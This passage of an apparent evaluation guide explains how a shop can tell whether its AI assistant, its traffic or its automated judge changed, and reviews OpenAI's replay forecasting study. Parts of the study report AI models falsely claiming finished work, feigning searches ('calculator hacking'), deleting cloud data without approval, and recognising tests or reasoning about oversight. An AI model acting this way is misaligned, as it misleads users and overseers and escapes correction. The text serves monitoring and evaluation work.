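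A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, repeated runs differed on only 5.6% of prompts, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that judges repeated their scores reliably but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way.

Automated judges can favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 72% of questions. Ayyagari cites earlier studies in which judges favoured longer answers and their own outputs. Answer order does not matter when the shop's judge grades one conversation at a time, but length and self-preference might. If a new version of the assistant writes longer replies or uses the same model as the judge, its scores could rise without any improvement for customers. Human reviewers should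 therefore label conversations from both versions before the shop accepts the higher score.

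## Finding whether the traffic, the model or the judge changed

When the shop's measured failure rate rises, the average score does not show whether the customers' requests, the assistant or the judge changed.

### How an average misleads

Suppose an assistant passes 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. If 20% of requests are hard, its overall pass rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. If hard requests rise to 40% of traffic, the overall rate falls to 78%, even though the pass rate for each kind of request is unchanged.

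The opposite error, missing a real decline because the traffic also changed, is more dangerous because it raises no alarm. Suppose 40% of requests are hard, and the assistant scores 90% on easy requests and 60% on hard ones, for an average of 78%. An update then lowers both scores by six points, while hard requests fall to 20% of traffic. The new average is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 54, which is again 78%.

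A formula separates the two effects. Let w be a group's share of traffic and s its pass rate, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. The change in the average is exactly

Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (s₀ + s₁)/2 + Σ (w₀ + w₁)/2 × (s₁ − s₀)

where both sums run over the groups. The first sum is the effect of the traffic mix, and the second is the effect of changes within groups. When hard requests become more common, the mix effect is −6 points and the within-group effect is zero. When the bad update coincides with easier traffic, the effects are +6 and −6. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 for comparing rates between populations.

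The formula also works for failure rates. Suppose delivery questions grow from a quarter of the shop's traffic to half, their failure rate rises from 11% to 13%, and everything else still fails 3% of the time. The overall failure rate rises from 5% to 8%. The change in mix accounts for 2.25 points of this rise (0.25 × 12 − 0.25 × 3), and the higher failure rate within delivery questions accounts for the other 0.75 points (0.375 × 2). With a week of samples from each period, the margin of error on the within-group effect is about 0.8 points, so the 0.75-point effect could be due to chance.

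The reliability of the split depends on how the groups are defined. If delivery questions used to be mostly about dates and are now mostly about missing parcels, that change in the mix will look like a decline within the delivery group. The shop should also assign groups from the customer's request, not the assistant's answer, since a change in the answers could otherwise move conversations between groups. Even with good groups, the within-group effect can come from either the assistant or the judge.

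### Comparing the requests themselves

Embeddings can reveal changes in traffic that no existing group captures. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. The shop can compute embeddings for requests from this week and from a baseline week, then measure how far apart the two sets are. One such measure, the energy distance, is twice the average distance between requests from different weeks, minus the average distance between requests within each of the two weeks. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

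Two samples of unchanged traffic differ a little by chance. To allow for this, a permutation test pools the requests from both weeks and splits them at random many times. If few random splits produce a distance as large as the one between the two weeks, the requests have probably changed.

According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial monitoring tools mostly rely on two simpler statistics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single number, such as message length. The Population Stability Index compares category shares by summing (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the categories. If hard requests rise from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.20.

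If hard requests fell from 40% to 20%, the index would also be 0.20, although the average score would improve. Embedding distances have the same limitation. They can show that customers are asking about something new, but not whether the assistant answers it well. A holiday campaign may bring many new questions that the assistant handles without trouble. If the shop shortens its return period and the assistant still quotes the old one, its answers are wrong even though the requests may not have changed. An alarm from embedding distances is therefore a reason to read and score the new requests.

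### Sending the same requests again

To rule out traffic as the cause, the shop can send the assistant a fixed set of requests, called probes, every day. Any lasting change in the answers must come from the assistant or something it depends on, such as the provider's model, the prompt or the document search. The assistant should answer the probes using frozen copies of orders and policies, so that ordinary changes in the shop's data don't affect the answers.

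The shop first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. As with judges, the answers can still vary at temperature zero, partly because the provider processes requests in batches whose size depends on server load.

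A judge can score the probes for quality. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The shop can keep the biases the same by storing the old answers and having today's judge score old and new answers together.

An average over all probes can hide a change, as an average over traffic can. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them clearly shifted. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) looks for changes on individual test items by running each one 50 times on each model version. With 50 runs, the measured pass rate of an item that passes 90% of the time has a margin of error of about 8 points, so this method can detect large changes on single items but not small ones.

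The probes also have to use the same settings as the live product. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour matched that of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A company that tests with reasoning on but serves customers with it off could miss this change.

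Probes can also miss a change if they reach the model by a different route than customers do. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Grok 4 to rate a pseudo-scientific text in October 2025 and again two weeks later. Its average rating on the website rose from 33.2 to 71.0 without any documented version change, but its average through the programming interface (API) was 24.8 both times. The shop should therefore send probes through the whole assistant, and can also send some directly to the provider's model. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause is probably in the shop's own prompt, software or document search.

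Fixed probes become less useful over time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) notes that public probes can end up in a model's training data and recommends adding fresh ones. Like curated test sets, probes also miss declines on kinds of requests they don't include.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known probe study, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

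Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model may have an ability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. They were replying to the many people who took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. They found that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", which made June look far worse. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

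Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures above come from this revised test. It still shows a large drop. The March version got most primes and most composites right, which contradicts the claim that it was only guessing. The choice of composites may explain part of the disagreement, because the researchers drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and therefore easy to recognise.

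The revised results still support the distinction between behaviour and ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version wrote it out but the June version did not, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that request, March scored 59.6% and June 51.0%, a much smaller gap than with it. In the programming task, the June version added formatting marks around its code that stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

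Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had lost ability, but concluded that its behaviour had changed for certain prompts. An operator needs to know about both kinds of change, because a program that can't handle extra formatting will fail even if the model is as capable as before. The repair also depends on which kind occurred, since a change in behaviour may need only a new prompt or a more tolerant program.

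In the study's null test, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version gave different answers to 2.8% of opinion questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, which is far too many to be ordinary variation. However, the versions were openly different releases, so the study did not show that a provider had changed a model without notice. In a later study cited by Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues tested one API name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 had reversed.

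### Detecting an unannounced model change

Newer methods test whether the answers to a probe still come from the same distribution, so they need neither a judge nor a known right answer. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several answers to each prompt from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They compare the texts position by position and test whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

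With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models in simulations. The alterations were watermarks, which hide a detectable pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published model. Each test cost less than $1. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed.

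A detected difference is not necessarily harmful. On a programming task, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Some pairs were far apart because they failed in different ways. Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that such a distance measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether the change is desirable.

Passing the test does not prove that a model is genuine either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes tests of services that resell access to other companies' models, and warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. One reseller's GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official model on two benchmarks.

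#### Token probabilities

A model uses a list of probabilities to choose each token, and some providers return part of that list. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" repeatedly and records the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the answer. These logarithms vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages and uses a permutation test to judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

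They tried three methods on five small models and 290 altered copies. The score in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a larger difference than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

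Model equality testing did worse here than in its own study, probably because many of the alterations were much smaller, the smallest being a single step of fine-tuning. The confidence intervals for the algebra questions and token probabilities overlap, so the only clear advantage of token probabilities is their lower cost.

The researchers also monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four providers about earlier suspicions. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the method missed. The method also works only where providers return token probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did.

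#### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A language model gives each token a score z, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. If a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at temperature 1, but to more than 99.99% at temperature 0.001. Seeing the same token every time then suggests that the model has changed.

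To find these prompts, the researchers send each of many short candidates three times at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each chosen prompt. Each later check takes 15 requests, three for each of five prompts. On altered copies of nine small models, this method scored 0.90, and a year of hourly checks costs about $2.20. A low-temperature version of model equality testing scored 0.88 and costs $67 for the same year of checks.

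The researchers then checked 53 live services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The notice is better evidence than a statistical signal alone, but it confirms only one of the eight changes. The method also fails for some reasoning models because providers may hide the first tokens those models generate.

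#### Distances between answers

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) embed the answers instead of the requests. Every few hours, their system sends 800 short requests, computes the energy distance between the new answers and a baseline, and accumulates the evidence in an e-process. In controlled tests, it detected changes in model family, version, serving software and quantization at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

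In December 2025, the system raised an alarm for a service run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. A month earlier, another provider's service had triggered an alarm at almost every check, while the same model served by its developer had triggered none. Leshin and colleagues note that varying infrastructure can make it hard to tell a single change from a service that is always unstable.

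Frequent alarms about harmless changes would burden the shop. It can use a cheap detector to decide when to run a larger set of scored probes, as the paper on token-probability tracking recommends. An engineer would then need to investigate only if the answers had become worse.

### Splitting live traffic at random

A random split compares two versions on real requests. The shop assigns each customer at random to the old or the new version, runs both during the same period, and scores a sample from each. Both versions receive the same mix of requests, apart from chance differences, and any change in traffic affects both. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, has added this kind of comparison to its product for AI agents.

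A split need not expose many customers to a bad update. If the shop sends 5% of its traffic to the new version, that version handles 5,000 conversations a day. Distinguishing a 7% failure rate from 5% takes about 2,200 scored conversations per version, which the new version would handle in about 11 hours. If the new version failed 7% of the time, it would cause about 100 extra failures a day, compared with 2,000 if every customer used it.

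Customers should stay with their assigned version, because someone who moves between versions may bring a problem from one into the other.

A split works only while both versions are available. If the provider replaces the model behind both without notice, their scores may fall together and the difference between them will stay near zero. The shop also can't run a split afterwards to investigate unless the provider still offers the old model.

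### Rescoring a fixed anchor set

None of these comparisons directly tests whether the judge has changed. This is worth checking because *LLM Judges as Raters* found that all five judge updates it examined changed how severely the judges scored essays. Some updates made the judge stricter and others made it more lenient, even for successive versions from the same model family, so an operator can't assume which way a new version will shift scores.

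In *Who Drifted*, Li tests whether the judge has changed by regularly having the current judge rescore an anchor set, a collection of outputs with human labels. The outputs and labels stay fixed, so a decline in the product can't affect these scores. A lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must therefore come from the judge.

Li's system runs two monitors. In the first, a cheap judge scores every output, a strong judge scores a sample, and a set of e-processes tests for falling quality in each topic. In the second, the strong judge rescores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, after every fifth output, and another set of e-processes tests whether that judge has become harsher or more lenient since the start.

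The system then chooses among three verdicts:

- **No change:** neither monitor raises an alarm.
- **Judge changed:** the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the quality monitor, or no more than W outputs after it.
- **Product changed:** the quality monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor does not do so within the next W outputs.

A judge that suddenly becomes harsher can also set off the quality alarm, so the waiting period W gives the anchor monitor time to detect a change in the judge. If both alarms sound within this period, the system attributes the change to the judge, because we can't tell from a changed judge's scores whether the product has also declined.

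#### The two judge changes

Li tested the system on simulated streams drawn from two datasets, HelpSteer2 (rated assistant answers) and TL;DR (rated summaries). Each test used 60 streams of 1,200 outputs, with any change beginning at output 300. Li simulated a worse product by drawing more low-quality outputs from one topic.

The first judge change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most criteria between 0.02 and 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The system detected the change in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams, after a median of about 500 outputs, and in 50 of 60 TL;DR streams, after a median of about 555. It never attributed the change to the product. This was partly guaranteed, because the quality monitor looks only for falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. With only 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 outputs, the system detected the change in 7% of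 streams.

The second change, a harder test of the verdicts, kept the same model but Li told it to score more strictly. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. The table shows the verdicts with a waiting period of 300 outputs, in the order no change / product / judge.

| What changed | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
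| Product only | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge only | 0 / 3 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
| Product and judge | 0 / 7 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 60 |

Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict when both the judge and the product changed, which gives 110 correct verdicts out of 120 on HelpSteer2 and 120 out of 120 on TL;DR. But in half of those streams the product had also become worse. A team can't tell this from the verdict, so it still has to check the product with a judge it trusts.

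The waiting period mattered more on HelpSteer2, where the judge's scores shifted less. With a waiting period of 50 outputs, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of the 120 streams in which the judge had changed, compared with ten for a waiting period of 300. Using too few anchors caused much higher error rates. In a test with 50 anchors and a waiting period of 50 outputs, where the judge's scores were artificially lowered by 0.25, the system attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of 60 TL;DR streams in which only the judge had changed.

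The rolling test described earlier gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams with the HelpSteer2 anchor scores. Li found a rate of 67% on TL;DR. Among streams with a real change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR. The test therefore seemed to detect changes quickly partly because it gave false alarms so often.

#### Costs and limits

The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. The cheap judge accounted for about 12 percentage points of this, the strong judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. A cheaper configuration cost 21% as much but missed most product declines. At Li's prices, the main configuration would cost about $1 per 1,000 outputs. Human labels for the 200 anchors would add over $200 at the price given earlier.

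This would be practical for the shop, which scores 1,000 outputs a day. Rescoring one anchor for every five of those scores would add 200 judge calls a day. A delay of 500 outputs would last about 12 hours, and a waiting period of 300 outputs would last about seven.

The results come from two artificial changes to one judge, and the researcher knew when each change began. An unannounced update to a model that keeps its name could be smaller than the switch from a Pro model to a Flash model, or could affect only some topics. Li's anchor monitor pools all topics, so it would be slower to detect a change confined to one of them.

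Anchors also need new labels when the standard changes. If the shop shortens its return period and updates the judge's instructions, the judge's scores will differ from old labels that reflect the previous policy. The anchor alarm would correctly detect the change in scoring, but the error would be in the labels rather than the judge.

When an alarm sounds, the shop should check the anchors first, because a changed judge makes the other scores hard to interpret. If the anchors are stable, it can calculate the effect of the traffic mix and then check the probes. The shop needs these further steps because Li's verdict of "product changed" could mean either a worse assistant or harder requests within a topic.

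Stable anchor scores do not guarantee that the judge scores new traffic correctly. If customers begin asking about a product the shop has never sold before, an unchanged judge may make many more mistakes on those conversations while its scores on the old anchors stay the same. The shop can discover this only if people label some of the new conversations.

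## How well curated tests predict live behaviour

Before each release, the shop runs its curated test set on the new version of the assistant. A better score is useful only if it predicts fewer failures for customers. One of the most direct checks of this is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used two methods to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measured how often they did.

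The first method used difficult curated prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The second method, replay, used an ordinary sample of past conversations.

### How replay works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after that message and have the new model write the next reply. A judge built on GPT-5 Thinking then labels each reply for each kind of failure, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge labels live replies using the same instructions.

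The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned deception, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. Even the most common category occurred in only 322 of every 100,000 live replies.

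### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. The curated prompts covered nine categories of harmful content, which gives 27 cases over three changes of model. In 13 of these, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the curated prompts did so in 7.

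Three of the curated prompts' six misses were in the extremism category. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and predicted no change. The live rate, however, moved from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000. A team can easily overlook this weakness because a perfect score on a curated set seems reassuring. Chance could explain some of the movement in the live rate, since 2 per 100,000 is only about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

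Over all 27 cases, the gap was smaller, with 20 correct for replay and 16 for the curated prompts. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the curated prompts did slightly better, with nine correct against replay's eight. Replay therefore did better only on the larger changes, which matter most to an operator.

### Predicting the rate

Replay also gives a rate directly. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

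A score on difficult prompts is not a live rate, so the researchers had to convert it. For each category, they fitted the line

log q = α log x + β

where x is the failure rate on the curated prompts and q is the live rate. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate the two numbers α and β, so the conversion was fragile. GPT-5.4 failed none of the curated prompts about non-violent crime, for example, and the line predicted a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4.

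The table shows some of Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the live rate of the previous model, GPT-5.2, which is the forecast if one assumes no change.

| Failure | Actual live rate | Replay | Curated prompts | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
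| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| False statements about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of failures among N live replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Replay scored better than the curated prompts in six of nine categories and better on average (p = 0.047).

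That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers changed their forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and it did not significantly beat the curated prompts (p = 0.135). In April, before seeing the live results, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts. The p-value for these was 0.006. After seeing the results, they corrected an error that had made the curated prompts look worse, which raised the p-value to 0.047. They do not treat this final figure as confirmation.

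Replay also did not beat the assumption that rates stay the same (p = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common failures dominate this average. Replay did much better on false statements about tools, but worse results on fabricated facts and calculator hacking offset that gain.

Replay came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Splitting the categories by size of change favours replay, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong where the change was large, and nobody knows before the release which categories those will be. Still, a no-change forecast can never warn of a bad release, so it is a poor substitute for a test even when its average error is small.

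### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. It was replay's best discovery, but also the behaviour that replay predicted least accurately. When the researchers later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the behaviour, so it would have come to light before release. However, they already knew about it, and finding one fairly common failure is weak evidence of how many others an audit would find.

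For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking tripled, although an operator relying on the forecast would have expected it to almost disappear.

An error like this can arise because the replay differs from the live product or because customers' requests have changed. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is the product of two ratios:

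live rate / forecast = (live rate / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / forecast)

The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithfully the replay reproduces the product. The second keeps the model and the replay software fixed and changes only the conversations, so it measures the effect of changed requests. If replay finds only half the failures that occur live, but the old conversations provoke twice as many as the new ones, the two errors cancel and the forecast is accurate only by chance.

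Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a replay, but they can't stop customers from changing their requests.

The shop can reduce the effect of an unfaithful replay by running both versions through it. Suppose the current version fails in 5% of live conversations but only 4% of replayed ones, and the new version fails in 6% of replayed ones. The new version fails 1.5 times as often in the replay, so a better forecast of its live failure rate is 1.5 times 5%, or 7.5%, rather than 6%. This assumes that the replay misses the same share of failures for both versions.

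OpenAI compares replays in this way in its system card for GPT-5.6. It also reports that same-model replays of GPT-5.5 typically differed from the live rates by a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar failures. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the old software until it has compared its forecasts with the live results.

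#### Replaying tool calls

Replay is hardest when the assistant uses tools. For example, an assistant that handles refunds must not issue real ones during a replay, but without any access to the payment system it would behave differently than it does live.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the replayed run from the real one. It mistook the replayed run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the second model could not tell the runs apart.

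That figure shows that the runs looked alike to one judge, but it doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts were. Some evidence on accuracy comes from GPT-5.6. Replay predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

### Variation within one deployment

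Failure rates can change a good deal without a new model. Williams and colleagues compared how much live rates varied from week to week under a single model with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the typical category, the weekly variation was larger. The change between models was larger only in roughly the quarter of categories with the largest movements.

OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during the deployments, which may explain some of this variation. The analysis left out GPT-5.4 because the available data covered too short a period.

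If the shop scores 7,000 conversations a week and 5% fail, its sampling error is about ±0.5 percentage points. But if ordinary weeks range from 4% to 6%, a baseline from a single good week will make the next ordinary week look like a decline. The shop should therefore measure how much its weekly failure rate varies over several weeks with no release, and use that to set its tolerance. Comparing the week before a release with the week after has the same weakness. Randomly splitting conversations between the two versions avoids it.

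Williams and colleagues replayed conversations drawn from long periods, to cover more kinds of request and even out seasonal differences. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. For the shop, recent conversations are a sensible default, except before a predictable change such as Christmas, when last December's conversations may be a better guide.

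### Whether the model recognises a test

A curated test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the tasks in conventional test sets. The conventional tasks were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

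A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. A monitor of the model's visible reasoning (the text a model writes before it answers) flagged explicit statements about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. The rate was 27% in a set of tests for scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims). In separate samples, OpenAI staff read the flagged cases and confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of internal coding conversations.

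The difficult curated prompts predicted live behaviour so poorly because they were selected from requests that earlier models had failed on, which are a small and unusual part of the traffic. Models recognising the prompts as tests probably doesn't explain it, because these prompts also came from real conversations. The shop can avoid obvious test cues by writing its curated cases in customers' own words.

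Models may get better at recognising replayed tasks as they improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but those came from a mix of models, so the gap between that rate and Astra's may partly reflect Astra's greater tendency to mention tests. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when the researchers excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness. Visible awareness therefore doesn't account for the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without saying so.

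### Repeating the study with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

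*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 in the original study, which used private conversations. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate.

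Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for the six categories of failure most closely tied to tool use, such as false claims of finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A shop that hasn't launched its assistant could use public chats to look for gross faults, but they contain few requests like those of its customers and no order records. It would do better to replay past conversations between customers and its human staff, then switch to the assistant's own traffic as soon as there is some.

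### What agreement with live rates cannot show

A forecast that matches the live rate shows only that the two measurements agree. In this study, both excluded business accounts, API use, OpenAI's own coding product, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore don't show how often the models fail in that traffic.

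The same judge also labelled the replies before and after release, so its errors affect both rates. If it misses half of all failures each time, both measured rates will be half the true rate, and the forecast will look perfect. False alarms would likewise inflate both rates.

OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier system cards, but in its GPT-5.5 system card it suspects that removing personal details from conversations led the judge to wrongly flag some facts as fabricated. Such errors can be more common for some models than others, which distorts comparisons between models as well as the measured rate of fabrication.

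Using a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge 15 models from four companies, and they warn that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Having people label a random sample of both the replayed and the live replies is a better check.

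Some judges relied on the model's visible reasoning because deception is hard to establish from an answer alone. With WildChat, hiding the reasoning raised the average error on these categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, so this evidence is becoming less informative. The shop can rely less on the reasoning because it can check the assistant's claims against its payment records.

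The study also covers one company's general chatbot and mostly rare safety failures. It did not measure ordinary wrong answers, which make up most of the shop's 5%, or test a curated set built to represent normal traffic. Such a set might predict live rates better than prompts chosen for their difficulty. The evidence against curated tests is therefore narrower than the headline result of 12 against seven suggests.

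### Replay before release or live scoring after it

The strongest argument for replay is that it can stop a bad version before any customer sees it. It also needs fewer conversations than a live comparison, because both versions answer the same requests. Let b be the share of requests on which only the new version fails, and c the share on which only the old one fails. The number of requests needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately

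n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If the new version introduces failures on 3% of requests and fixes existing failures on 1%, the failure rate rises from 5% to 7%. Detecting that rise takes about 780 requests with replay, compared with about 2,200 conversations per version in a live comparison. The smaller sample is enough only if the two versions usually fail on the same requests. If their failures were unrelated, replay would also require about 2,200.

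Replay keeps the old version's earlier replies in a conversation and has the new version write only the next one. Live scoring also covers what happens after that reply. For example, if the new version of a shop assistant asks every customer for an order number first, replay can't show how many will give up and leave. OpenAI's preliminary experiments found no meaningful gain from simulating further turns, but those experiments covered rare failures in general chat, and a shop assistant may spend several turns on one problem.

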